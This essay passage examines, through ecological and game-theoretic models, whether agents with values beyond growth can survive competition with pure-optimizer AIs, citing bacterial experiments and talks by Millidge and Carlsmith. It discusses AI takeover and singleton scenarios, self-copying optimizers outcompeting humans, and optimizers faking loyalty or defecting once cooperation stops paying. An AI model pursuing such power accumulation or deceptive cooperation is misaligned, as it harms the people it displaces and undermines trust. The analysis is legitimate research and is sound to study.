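In *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024) drew colonization rates at random and found that about half the species in a large pool survived, regardless of the pool's size. Each survivor excluded weaker competitors that colonized only slightly faster. Field tests of whether real species face this trade-off have had mixed results.

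The mechanism suits value-rich agents poorly. Their spending makes them spread more slowly, so they would have to be the stronger type, able to evict optimizers from any territory they reached. Caring about music or friendship does not obviously make an agent good at that. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) points out that when stronger competitors cannot displace weaker ones, coexistence in this kind of model requires exactly balanced demographic rates. Secure property rights would protect what value-rich agents already owned, but they would also prevent eviction and therefore this kind of coexistence.

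### Darwinian demons

Trade-offs are common in nature. Some tropical trees grow fast and die young while others grow slowly and live long, according to Journal of Ecology Blog's *How do hundreds of tree species occupy tropical forests?* (2025). Ecologists call a hypothetical organism without trade-offs a Darwinian demon. It would breed immediately, have unlimited offspring and never die, and it would displace everything else.

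*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* argues that such a demon cannot evolve because trade-offs are universal. *Different but equal* attributes these trade-offs to physics and ecology, which allow only some combinations of traits. Species evolve towards the limits of what is possible, where they can improve one ability only by giving up some of another.

A software optimizer would face physical limits too. A chip designed for one task can do it with less energy than a general-purpose chip, but is less useful for anything else. However, the optimizer could build one copy for mining and another for trading, each as specialized as its rivals, and use the profits from both for the same goal. Each copy would face trade-offs, but the group could compete in every niche. A biological lineage that spreads into many niches splits into species with separate interests, but copies with a shared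 goal would not split in this way unless their values diverged. Miners and traders might therefore coexist indefinitely, but all of them might be optimizers.

The cost of entering a niche could still keep optimizers out. An optimizer that earns 5% a year on its capital won't spend 100 units to enter a niche that yields 3 units a year, so value-rich agents already established there can carry on. But this niche is safe only because its returns are low, so its occupants may grow slowly too. When better opportunities run out and the optimizer can earn only 2% elsewhere, the niche becomes worth entering.

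### Interchangeable resources

Tilman distinguishes essential resources, all of which an organism needs, from substitutable ones, which can replace each other. A data center needs both chips and electricity, so they are physically essential. Two kinds of agent that used them in different proportions might coexist as the diatoms do.

Trade weakens that separation because agents can exchange one resource for another at market prices. An agent with spare chips can sell them and buy electricity, so its total wealth limits it more than its stock of either one. Computing power is more directly interchangeable, since the same processors can run a composer's software one day and factory-design software the next. A value-rich agent that rents them must outbid every optimizer with a use for them.

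In Tilman's model, two species that use perfectly substitutable resources in proportion to their abundance can coexist only on an "infinitely thin line" of supply conditions. Off that line, one species has the advantage. A fully liquid market would similarly push ρ towards 1. Tilman also found that when species always switch to the more rewarding resource, no more of them can coexist than there are resources, however patchily the resources are distributed.

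Real markets are not fully liquid. Electricity is costly to send over long distances, some assets are hard to sell, and laws restrict who may buy land or weapons. These frictions keep ρ below 1, but they protect anyone who already holds a local resource, including an optimizer. They help value-rich agents only where those agents acquired the resource first or have some lasting advantage in keeping it.

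### Comparative advantage and cheap copies

Economists have a standard reason to expect that a less capable producer can still find work. Suppose an optimizer can make 20 machines or 10 designs an hour, and a value-rich agent can make 2 machines or 5 designs. The optimizer is better at both, but it gives up two machines for each design it makes, while the value-rich agent gives up only 0.4 of a machine. The value-rich agent therefore has a comparative advantage in designs, and both gain if they trade designs for machines one for one.

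The optimizer gains from this trade because its own time is scarce. But suppose it can run another copy of itself for one unit of energy an hour. Each copy makes ten designs an hour, so competition among copies drives the price of a design down to a tenth of a unit. The value-rich agent still has a comparative advantage in designs and earns more from them than from machines, but an hour's work now brings in only half a unit of energy. If it needs a full unit an hour to stay alive, it cannot live on its wages.

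A value-rich agent that owns productive machines, like the violinist with her factory, need not live on wages. But trade also enriches the optimizer, so comparative advantage does not stop value-rich agents' share of resources from shrinking.

### Customers who want something different

Demand might protect value-rich agents better than skill does. Some listeners might want a song because the person who wrote it loves music. An optimizer could imitate the song, but it could not honestly claim to love music. Unlike most niches, this one depends on the seller's values.

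Pure optimizers would buy such songs only if the purchase helped them grow. If the only customers are other value-rich agents, the money just circulates within the group. The niche supports growth only if outsiders with their own wealth also care who made the product.

Differences in demand can help less productive firms survive alongside more productive ones. In his 2011 review *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reported that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If productivity played the role of fitness in Chesson's inequality, two such plants could coexist only if their niche overlap were below about 0.52. The comparison is loose because the gap could persist even if inefficient plants kept failing and new ones kept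 replacing them.

In their 2008 paper *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied survival among American plants that made nearly uniform products, including concrete, bread and ice. They separated each plant's technical efficiency from the demand for its output. Both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. A less efficient plant could stay open if enough customers preferred to buy from it.

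Customers often prefer a supplier because it is close. Concrete is expensive to haul, so builders buy it nearby. In earlier work on concrete, Syverson found that inefficient plants were less common in dense markets, where customers could easily switch suppliers. Cheaper transport and easier comparison between sellers would weaken the protection that distance gives inefficient sellers. A preference for value-rich sellers might last longer, if customers could tell them from imitators.

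### Do niches stay apart?

Competition can push species into different niches, because individuals unlike their rivals face less competition. But selection can also draw species together, towards whichever way of life is most productive. Pastore, Barabás and colleagues (2021) modelled these two pressures in *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*. They placed two species on a single trait axis, such as beak size. Growth slowed with distance from one optimal trait value, and competition weakened as the species moved apart.

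The outcome depended heavily on the breadth of the environment, which sets how steeply growth falls as a species' traits move away from the optimum. In one version of the model, two species whose average traits lie on opposite sides of the optimum, each two units from it, have a niche overlap of 0.29. That distance reduces each species' growth by about 6% of its maximum if the breadth is 8, but by about 44% if it is 3. Species tended to move apart and coexist in broad environments, but in narrow ones they tended to converge until one excluded the other. When overlap and competitive ability both changed a lot, one species usually died out.

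Pastore and colleagues conclude that evolution often destroys coexistence. Their review of four experiments also gives little reason to expect niches to separate on their own. Niche overlap fell among competing strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. It did not change among single-celled organisms living in pitcher plants or among duckweeds, where evolution reversed which species was dominant. In the fourth experiment, a native grass became a stronger competitor against an invasive one without any change in the traits the researchers measured.

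For value-rich agents, a broad environment is one in which many technologies work almost equally well, so they lose little by earning a living differently from the optimizers. If one technology is far better than the rest, both kinds of agent will adopt it and compete for the same inputs.

Learning programs can specialize much faster than species evolve. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) had eight programs compete at forecasting in six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York traffic. Each domain switched between several regimes, such as rising and falling markets, and every program could choose from the same five forecasting methods. Only the winner of each round learned from its success, and its preference for the current regime grew stronger.

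Li measured specialization on a scale from 0, for a program with no preferred regime, to 1, for a program that preferred only one. Programs averaged 0.75 when they received a bonus for winning in their favorite regime and 0.33 without the bonus, compared with 0.13 for programs that chose their methods at random. With four regimes, a program that gave 70% of its preference to one and split the rest evenly would score about 0.32. Competition alone therefore produced moderate specialization. Li argues that it would not produce specialization if there were only one regime, or if one method were best in all of them.

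These programs could not die, multiply or take over one another's resources, so the experiment did not test whether specialization helps a weaker competitor survive. Also, the index measures how narrow each program's preferences are, so several programs in the same regime could all score highly. With eight programs and four regimes in most domains, some programs had to share a regime.

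## Does becoming rare give value-rich agents an advantage?

Occupying a different niche protects value-rich agents only as long as optimizers stay out of it. Value-rich agents might also survive under negative frequency dependence, where a type does better as it becomes rarer. Under positive frequency dependence, a type does better as it becomes more common, so one that gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

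Negative frequency dependence comes from enemies as well as niche differences. A parasite adapted to one host spreads easily where that host is common and poorly where it is scarce, so parasites do the most harm to the dominant species.

### How strong must the penalty be?

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. A type's fitness is the factor by which it multiplies in each period, relative to an optimizer that faces no penalty. Value-rich agents spend a fraction *s* of their resources on their values, so their fitness is 1 − *s*. Optimizers have a fitness of 1 − *dx*, where *x* is their share of the population and *d* is the penalty they would face if they were the whole population.

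A few optimizers among value-rich agents escape almost all of the penalty, so they can always increase. A few value-rich agents among optimizers have fitness 1 − *s*, while the optimizers have fitness 1 − *d*, so the value-rich agents can increase only if *d* exceeds *s*. If it does, both types persist and settle where their fitnesses are equal, at *x* = *s*/*d*.

With *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.25, optimizers settle at 40% of the population. If they start at 90%, their fitness is 0.775 and the value-rich agents' is 0.9, so the optimizers' share falls to about 89% in the next period. If they start at 10%, their fitness is 0.975 and their share rises to about 11%.

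When *s* = 0.3, the same penalty does not keep value-rich agents from dying out. The optimizers' lead shrinks from 0.3 when they are rare to 0.05 when nearly everyone is an optimizer, so value-rich agents only decline more slowly as they become rare.

### Rarity in Lenski's flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, to watch them evolve. Every day, researchers move about 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The liquid is well mixed and holds no predators or other species, so it should offer few opportunities for coexistence.

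Even there, rarity usually helps. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested strains with one or two of the mutations that had benefited the bacteria early in the experiment. They started each contest with one strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture and tracked its share over two daily cycles. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and in most of these it shrank as the strain spread. But the researchers saw the advantage become a disadvantage in only two pairs. In the model's terms, *d* was usually above zero but seldom above *s*.

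Ascensao and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to the food supply. When the faster strain is common, the glucose runs out sooner, so the strain's advantage has less time to build up. By their equations, a strain that grows 10% faster but is otherwise identical exhausts the glucose in about 9% less time, so its lead per cycle is about 9% smaller when it is common than when it is rare. This effect can never make the slower strain the better competitor. In simulations, frequency dependence as strong as that observed typically delayed a mutant's takeover by hundreds of generations.

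Stable coexistence needs something stronger, and in one of Lenski's populations it came from cross-feeding, in which one type lives partly on another's waste. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023) worked out the mechanism in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. The large-colony L type grows about 20% faster on glucose than the S type but excretes more acetate. When the glucose runs out, both types stop growing while they adjust to feeding on acetate. The S type restarts sooner and eats the acetate before the L type is ready. S therefore gains when L is common, because there is plenty of acetate, but when L is rare there is little acetate and L's faster growth on glucose gives it the advantage.

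Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the two types in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and every mixture reached a stable balance after several days. But L died out when they added a large dose of acetate each day, because S no longer depended on L's waste. L also died out when they replaced the glucose with glycerol. The bacteria excrete no acetate when they grow on glycerol, and L grows on it more slowly than S does.

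Such coexistence is common in this experiment. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, nine of the 12 populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes another case of cross-feeding, in a population that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

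A value-rich agent might likewise live on what optimizers throw away, such as outdated machines. But the S bacteria survive only because bacteria that grow fast on glucose are slow to switch to acetate, and an optimizer could escape that trade-off by making copies of itself that specialize in different resources.

A lineage that benefits from being rare can still go extinct if its rival improves fast enough. In another of Lenski's populations, two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations before one died out. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, revived frozen bacteria from generation 10,000 and had the lineages compete again. The eventual winner was 5.4% fitter than its rival when it made up a tenth of the mixture, 2.9% fitter at half and 0.9% fitter at nine tenths.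 It kept gaining mutations that helped at any frequency, and by generation 15,000 it had driven the other lineage extinct.

In the model, this corresponds to a gap *s* that grows until it exceeds *d*. Value-rich agents would face the same danger if optimizers put more into research and kept improving faster. A penalty large enough to protect value-rich agents today might be too small a century later.

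### Rock, paper, scissors

Types can also hold each other back in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. If rock becomes common, paper spreads and rock declines, and then scissors spread and paper declines. Such loops seem to be rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread in microbes, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*.

*Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, describes the best-studied loop, which involves three strains of *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, because making toxin slows growth even more.

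In 2002, biologists tested whether this loop keeps all three strains alive. They grew some of the bacteria on plates and used velvet to transfer the colonies to fresh plates each day in the same arrangement. All three strains survived the week on these plates. In shaken flasks, and on plates where they scrambled the arrangement at every transfer, only the resistant strain remained in detectable numbers.

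Mixing broke the loop because it let the toxin reach sensitive bacteria everywhere at once. The toxin producers wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers because nothing was left to outgrow it. On the undisturbed plates, each strain could displace only its neighbors. The patches held by the three strains kept shifting, but no strain lost all its territory at once.

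Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, calculated how much individuals in a loop can move before types die out. They simulated three types on a square grid, where individuals killed neighbors of one other type, bred into empty spaces and sometimes swapped places. When individuals moved slowly, the types formed rotating spirals and all of them survived. Faster movement made the spirals larger, and once they outgrew the grid, two types died out. Each type was equally likely to be the survivor. With equal rates of killing and breeding, the two types died out when a typical individual explored more than about 0.045% of the grid in one generation.

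Software could easily exceed such a limit. An optimizer that can start a copy in any data center competes with everyone at once, like bacteria in a shaken flask. Slow connections, closed borders, or the years signals take to travel between stars would restore some distance between competitors.

Loops can collapse even without mixing if some members beat their targets faster than others do. Liao, Miano and colleagues engineered three strains of *E. coli* that each killed one of the others with a different toxin (*Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, 2020). They spread the strains at random on plates at five starting densities and followed them for up to 30 days. At four densities, the strain with the weakest toxin always took over. At the fifth, all three lasted the full 30 days because a small patch of one strain had survived an early attack.

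The strain with the weakest toxin won because it killed its target the most slowly. That target quickly eliminated the third strain, the only one that could kill the eventual winner. The winner then slowly eliminated its target. When Liao and colleagues reversed the direction of the loop, the strain with the weakest toxin won again.

So a loop can favor a competitor that looks weak, but this gives little reason to expect that value-rich agents would benefit. The winning strain still had to beat one of its rivals outright, and spending on art does not enable an agent to do that.

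### Does the penalty fall on optimizers?

In a December 2025 talk in San Diego, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used frequency dependence to question whether competition among many AIs would leave only pure optimizers. Even among plankton, no single "uber-plankton" has taken over. Millidge argued that when one species does very well, the others evolve to counter it and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compared this to politics, where rivals band together against anyone who is about to take over.

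Joe Carlsmith's related point in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) is that competitiveness has no single scale, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can still beat A. His example is a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. This is closer to a difference in niche than to such a loop, but it also leaves room for more than one winner.

Both arguments make it less likely that one strategy will conquer everything, but they do not show that any of the survivors will be value-rich. For example, three kinds of software agent could compete the way the three strains of bacteria do. Thieves rob unguarded agents. Unguarded agents outgrow guarded ones because they put no resources into security. Guarded agents outlast thieves because thieves cannot rob them and they put no resources into break-in tools. All three could coexist without devoting anything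 to art or friendship. Carlsmith suggests that a world of power-maximizers might be as diverse and changeable as an ecosystem.

Variety among optimizers can even eliminate value-rich agents, as in the niche model. If each variety's penalty depends only on its own share of the population, as it would if each had its own parasite, value-rich agents survive beside *k* varieties only if *d* exceeds *ks*. With *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.25, they can survive beside two varieties but not three.

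The penalty must also spare value-rich agents. A computer virus that exploits a flaw in the most common software harms everyone who runs that software, whatever they care about. If value-rich agents use the same programs as optimizers in order to keep up, they catch the same viruses, and the optimizers keep their lead.

Coalitions have a similar limitation, because they form against a powerful agent rather than a common type of agent. If a thousand separate optimizers each own a thousandth of the world's wealth, none is powerful enough to provoke a coalition, even if together they have displaced every value-rich agent. And if the strongest power were value-rich, a coalition of optimizers would have the same reason to bring it down. For coalitions to protect value-rich agents, their members would have to act against optimizers because they are optimizers, for instance by refusing to trade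 with them.

A reader who commented on Millidge's talk raised the further doubt that, although machines might well form coalitions and build trust, those coalitions need not include humans or any machine able to enjoy them. The reader compared such a future to a world containing only corporations.

### When success feeds on itself

Positive frequency dependence gives an advantage to whichever type is already common. It appeared in only two pairs of strains in Ascensao and colleagues' experiment, but toxins can produce a stronger effect. *Spatial structure* explains that toxin producers rarely thrive in a well-mixed liquid while they are scarce, because each producer lowers its own fitness by making toxin, while its competitors share the benefit of the killing. Once producers are numerous, they make enough toxin to eliminate the sensitive strain.

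The winner then depends on who is established first, which ecologists call a priority effect. A small change to the model shows how this works. Suppose that there is no penalty for being common and that each type instead gains a bonus of *b* times its own share of the population. The bonus might come from shared technical standards, as with Bostrom's modules. Optimizers then have a fitness of 1 + *bx*, and value-rich agents have a fitness of 1 − *s* + *b*(1 − *x*). Optimizers do better whenever

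*x* > (*b* − *s*) / 2*b*

With *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.25, the threshold is 30%. Optimizers that start above it take over completely, and those that start below it die out, so the two types do not coexist in either case. Value-rich agents can keep optimizers out if they are established first and *b* is greater than *s*. But with these values they need more than 70% of the population, and if they fall below that level, they do not recover.

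Starting positions can matter as well as starting numbers. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, the strain with the strongest toxin could win only when it started at the center of concentric rings, where the strain in the middle ring shielded it from its enemy.

Success may lead to further success more strongly for software agents than for bacteria. An optimizer that wins more computer chips can use them to run more copies of itself, which can then win more chips. Conquest has always tended to work this way too, since captured land funds troops who can take more. Millidge argues that the ancient Egyptians did not end up ruling the world because large empires are hard to run. A pharaoh must rely on generals who may want the throne and officials who may keep the taxes. These coordination problems put larger empires at a disadvantage. An AI that sends out exact copies of itself and stays in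 constant contact with them might have few such problems.

Better communication would also help the opposing coalition, and Millidge expects AIs to cooperate more easily than humans because they could share their thoughts directly and check each other for deception. A power can be much stronger than any single rival and still be weaker than all of them together. If one power holds 40% of the world's military strength and six others hold 10% each, the leader is four times as strong as any rival, but the six together outmatch it by 60 to 40. If poor coordination wastes half their strength, the leader wins by 40 to 30.

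More generally, a coalition that can use a fraction *c* of its strength can stop a leader who holds less than *c*/(1 + *c*) of total strength. That limit is a half if the coalition wastes nothing and a third if it wastes half. A leader growing below the limit provokes more resistance, which is negative frequency dependence, but growth beyond the limit makes resistance less likely to succeed. Millidge accordingly lists roughly equal power as one of the conditions for lasting cooperation.

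### The singleton as an end state

Millidge concedes that these dynamics may end in a singleton. AIs that can merge might find it more rewarding to join a large combined mind than to stay independent, and each new member could make joining more attractive to the rest. A singleton is also hard to leave, which is why Millidge calls it "the fixed point" in the talk. Even a 1% chance per century of a permanent singleton forming would add up to about a 63% chance over 10,000 years.

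Minds might stop short of merging into one. Millidge suggests that they could merge for a particular purpose and then separate, as slime mold cells do. The speed of light also limits how large a single mind can usefully become. A mind spread around a star would need minutes to complete a thought, and one spanning two stars would need years, so a mind expanding to another star would have to send out successors that think for themselves. If their values drifted far enough from the original's, separate agents would be competing again.

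A singleton that formed through mergers would not have to be a pure optimizer, because agents would join only on terms they accepted. Millidge mentions a proposal to combine the members' goals and give some more weight than others, like shares in a company. If the weights reflected each member's power, value-rich agents whose share of the world's resources was shrinking would get better terms by merging early than by holding out.

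## Do leisure, art and friendship pay for themselves?

A value-rich agent with no niche of its own and no advantage from rarity might still survive if its value spending slows its growth less than it seems to. A holiday can leave a worker more productive, a concert can impress a business partner, and friends can help each other through a bad year. Suppose an agent gives up 20% of its potential growth for things it enjoys, but three quarters of that spending returns as much growth as it uses. Its *s* is then only 5%. In the niche model with an overlap of 0.85, lowering *s* from 20% to 5% lets the agent keep a stable share of about 34% instead of going extinct.

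This is an equalizing mechanism, so if niches overlap completely, it can delay exclusion but not prevent it. A pure optimizer will also take time off whenever doing so helps it grow. Value-rich agents are therefore at a disadvantage only to the extent that they spend more on leisure, art and friendship than a rival interested only in growth would.

### Productive rest

The best-known evidence that rest makes up for lost working time comes from British arms factories in the First World War, where men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to study fatigue. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalyzed the figures the committee's investigators collected. The main set covers 122 working weeks for four groups of workers who made shell parts in one large factory. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a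 week.

Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Output was also about 10% lower in weeks that included Sunday work than in weeks with the same total hours and Sunday off. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, so 22 extra hours of leisure a week did not reduce the factory's output.

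A follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), examined the hypothesis that a long week tires workers and leaves them too little time to recover before the next one. The dataset is small by modern standards, and people may work differently in wartime. The data may also understate fatigue, because workers who fell ill from long hours were not there to produce anything.

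An optimizer that ran this factory would also have closed it on Sundays. Competition favors the amount of rest that maximizes output and works against any more than that. Carlsmith compares the result to a demanding job that allows just enough vacation.

A little extra rest reduces output only slightly, however, because output changes slowly near its peak. In Pencavel's estimates, output rises in proportion to weekly hours up to 49 and peaks at 63. On a smooth curve with that shape, a 56-hour week yields only about 3% less than a 63-hour week, but a 40-hour week yields about 29% less. The effect on growth could be larger. If workers consume half of what they produce at the peak, a 3% drop in output removes 6% of the surplus they could invest.

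Munitions workers needed Sundays off because human bodies tire. Software may not tire, and an upload that did could restart each morning from a copy saved when it was rested. If the most productive amount of leisure for such agents is close to zero, nearly all their leisure counts towards *s*.

### Art as a display of quality

Art and play might also benefit the agents that engage in them by advertising qualities that others cannot see directly. The standard example is the peacock's tail, a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health.

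The same logic could apply to wealth. Suppose a reputation for solvency is worth 15 units to any agent. A lavish concert costs a rich agent 10 units, but it would cost a struggling agent 20, because that agent would have to sell equipment to pay for it. Only the rich agent gains from holding a concert (5 units), so lenders can treat concerts as evidence of wealth.

Bostrom could not rule out that display would preserve art and play in this way, but he gave three reasons to doubt it. One is that much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves do not need.

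Advanced agents may also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and future auditors might inspect a client's mind or accounts directly. If an audit uses 1 unit in the example above, the rich agent gains 14 units instead of 5, so an agent that still relies on concerts falls 9 units behind one that uses audits.

Bostrom's last reason is that a costly display may have no value in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Bostrom wondered whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

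The point about mates is the weakest of the three, since agents that reproduce by copying still need to impress lenders and allies. Audits are a more serious threat to display, but they work better for some qualities, such as an ally's wealth, than for others, such as whether it will still be loyal in 20 years. Even where display survives, optimizers can pay for it too, so a concert shows that the host has money to spare but not that it loves music.

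### Affection as a tool of cooperation

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that competition produced many human values. Affection helps animals keep partners who return favors. Play and curiosity lead them to explore. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Human societies then built on these drives to create abstract values such as duty and justice, which each generation teaches to the next. Because cooperation has evolved many times in different species, Millidge thinks competing AIs might arrive at similar values.

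This would happen only under certain conditions. Some make cooperation worthwhile, such as roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, ways to communicate, and memories of how others have treated them. Others explain why agents would need values to cooperate. Cheating must be possible, because otherwise many of the values that restrain it would have no use. Computation must also be scarce, because a rule like "Thou shalt not steal" is useful for agents that cannot work out which thefts would go unpunished.

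AIs may not meet these conditions. If they could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible. If one AI wanted only paperclips and another only staplers, they would have less to trade than two humans with many wants. A sufficiently capable AI might also calculate in each situation whether betrayal would benefit it. Millidge expects such AIs to still cooperate and build something like a civilization, but without what moral philosophers mean by values.

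Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to think that computation will always be demanding enough to require shortcuts. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than any computer could check, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Heylighen argues that values solve this problem by directing attention to what matters. An animal that spits out a bitter berry does not need to work out whether it is poisonous, because its dislike of the taste stands in for natural selection.

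If Heylighen is right, even a pure optimizer needs something like values to guide its choices, but these could be very different from a love of art or friends. A chess program uses rough shortcuts to score positions without enjoying chess, and an optimizer's shortcuts could all concern growth. Heylighen also holds that natural selection promotes selfishness and eliminates organisms whose shortcuts systematically mislead them. Fondness for music would therefore survive as a shortcut only if following it usually helped.

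### Cooperation without friendship

Evidence that cooperation can win a competition is fairly strong. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) tested a program that infers what other players are thinking. In an evolutionary contest, it beat existing strategies that follow fixed rules, and it sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions. It cooperated even in one-off encounters, as long as others could observe them.

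A reader who commented on Millidge's talk argued that real friendship means caring about someone for their own sake. By this argument, an agent that cooperates because it benefits will turn on its allies once the benefit ends, and one that cooperates out of habit will do so a little later. The reader also doubted that agents would keep cooperative habits to save computation. People rely on countless unexamined habits but drop them quickly when circumstances change. For example, someone who wears high heels for the first time soon learns a new way to walk.

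A simple game shows how an agent can cooperate without caring. Two partners each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following amount:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, an optimizer defects because that earns more whatever its partner does. If the game may continue and the partner will never cooperate again after a defection, defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while cooperating earns 3 each time. The optimizer then earns more by cooperating, as long as the chance of another round is always above one half. But it may cooperate for years and then defect in the last round, which a friend would not do.

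Another commenter feared that human cooperativeness works only because everyone involved is human. People often cooperate when it is not in their immediate interest, and selfish agents that copy themselves quickly could exploit this. Someone defending the talk replied that competition does not always produce goodness, but has done so at least once, in human evolution.

### When others can see an agent's preferences

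The friend's refusal to defect in the last round becomes an advantage if partners can see it in advance. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on the resources they gain. Preferences that ignore some of those gains can still spread if they change how others behave.

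Suppose agents play the game above for one round with partners they meet at random. Some are optimizers, and the others are loyal, meaning they would rather return a partner's cooperation than exploit it. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, two loyal agents cooperate and earn 3 each. A loyal agent that meets an optimizer expects betrayal, so both defect and earn 1 each. If *q* is the loyal share of the population, loyal agents average 1 + 2*q*, and optimizers earn 1.

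If agents cannot tell who is loyal, loyal agents that cooperate with everyone average 3*q*, while the optimizers that exploit them average 1 + 4*q*. Loyal agents therefore lose ground whatever their share of the population. If they protect themselves by always defecting, their loyalty earns them nothing.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved more general results for two-person games in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, as mutual cooperation is in this game. Otherwise it must be a Nash equilibrium, here mutual defection, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

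Real agents fall somewhere in between. An optimizer that sometimes passes for loyal earns 5 each time it fools a loyal agent. When half the population is loyal, loyal agents earn more than optimizers if impostors succeed less than 40% of the time. When only a tenth is loyal, the limit drops to about 15%, because there are more impostors and fewer genuine partners.

Occasional but reliable information can undermine selfish behavior. Dekel and colleagues found that a Nash equilibrium may become unstable even if players only rarely get a signal that fully reveals their partner's preferences. In the game, loyal agents could defect by default and cooperate only when both partners are certain of each other, so they would lose nothing and sometimes gain. But Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that if the signal reveals almost nothing, every equilibrium in which each player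 would lose by deviating alone remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

Value-rich agents face a difficulty because visibility makes loyalty advantageous, but not art. Suppose loyal agents also spend 0.2 units a round on art. They average 0.8 + 2*q*, so they beat optimizers only if they make up more than 10% of the population. Below that, they meet one another too rarely to make up for the 0.2 units, so they fail the invasion criterion. They could solve this problem by seeking each other out and dealing only with each other, which would earn them 2.8 units a round however rare they were. But loyal agents that skipped the art would earn 3 and gradually replace them.

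Visible preferences do not guarantee kindness either, because the results depend on which preferences a model allows. "Almost anything is stable" was the subtitle of the first circulated version of Herold and Kuzmics's paper on perfectly observable preferences.

Machines might be able to inspect each other's preferences much better than humans can, which should help loyal agents find partners. But the same technology might let an optimizer prove that it will keep a particular promise. It could then earn 3 from each deal without caring about anyone. Traders who insisted on certain rules might accept such proof. If partners demanded genuine loyalty, an optimizer could build a loyal agent to deal with them on its behalf. Some real friendship might then exist in a world that optimizers controlled, for as long as it was useful to them.

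### What would a world of optimizers contain?

Carlsmith suggests that such a world might be less bleak than people assume, because at least learning would continue. Pure optimizers that spread through space would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. When a questioner objected that a mindless blight might spread just as well, Carlsmith replied that competitors would probably need intelligence eventually if they had to fight other capable agents.

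He considers it an open question whether consciousness would survive. Any agent that models the world, models itself and reflects on its own thinking might be conscious, in which case competition would not remove consciousness. But consciousness could still disappear in Bostrom's economy of rented mental modules, which might contain no single unit that does all three.

Heylighen instead ties feeling to having a body that must constantly maintain itself and that events can harm. Current language models have no such body, so Heylighen concludes that they feel nothing. An optimizer that had to get its own energy and repair its own parts would come closer to meeting this condition, but one that ran in a data center where others handled the power and cooling might not.

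Carlsmith is more doubtful about other goods. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure would accompany getting what one wants. Some people see beauty in anything that works well, such as a gazelle, but he points out that missiles also work well and are not especially beautiful. Competition may reward kindness towards useful partners, but it gives agents little reason to be kind to the weak.

The more general argument behind these doubts is that two things that usually go together, such as beauty and good design, tend to stop occurring together when agents push hard for only one of them. If a plainer design works slightly better, optimizers will choose it. Another questioner proposed that goods nobody has thought of yet might appear instead, but Carlsmith thinks any specific thing is unlikely to arise by accident.

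Carlsmith compares a world of optimizers to nature as it is now, which some people admire and others find terrible. Such a world would still have wars. He thinks it might be acceptable, but he considers the chance of a very bad outcome high enough that people should not leave competition unrestrained.

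## Are value-rich agents safer if the optimizers need them?

Pure optimizers have a reason to spare value-rich agents who supply something the optimizers cannot easily get elsewhere. Ecologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, such as when bees feed on nectar and carry pollen between flowers. Humans and AI systems might have a similar relationship as long as the AI systems depend on people for repairs, electricity or hardware. But even if AI systems as a group need humans, each system may do best by leaving the others to look after the humans.

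### Why mutual benefit is not enough

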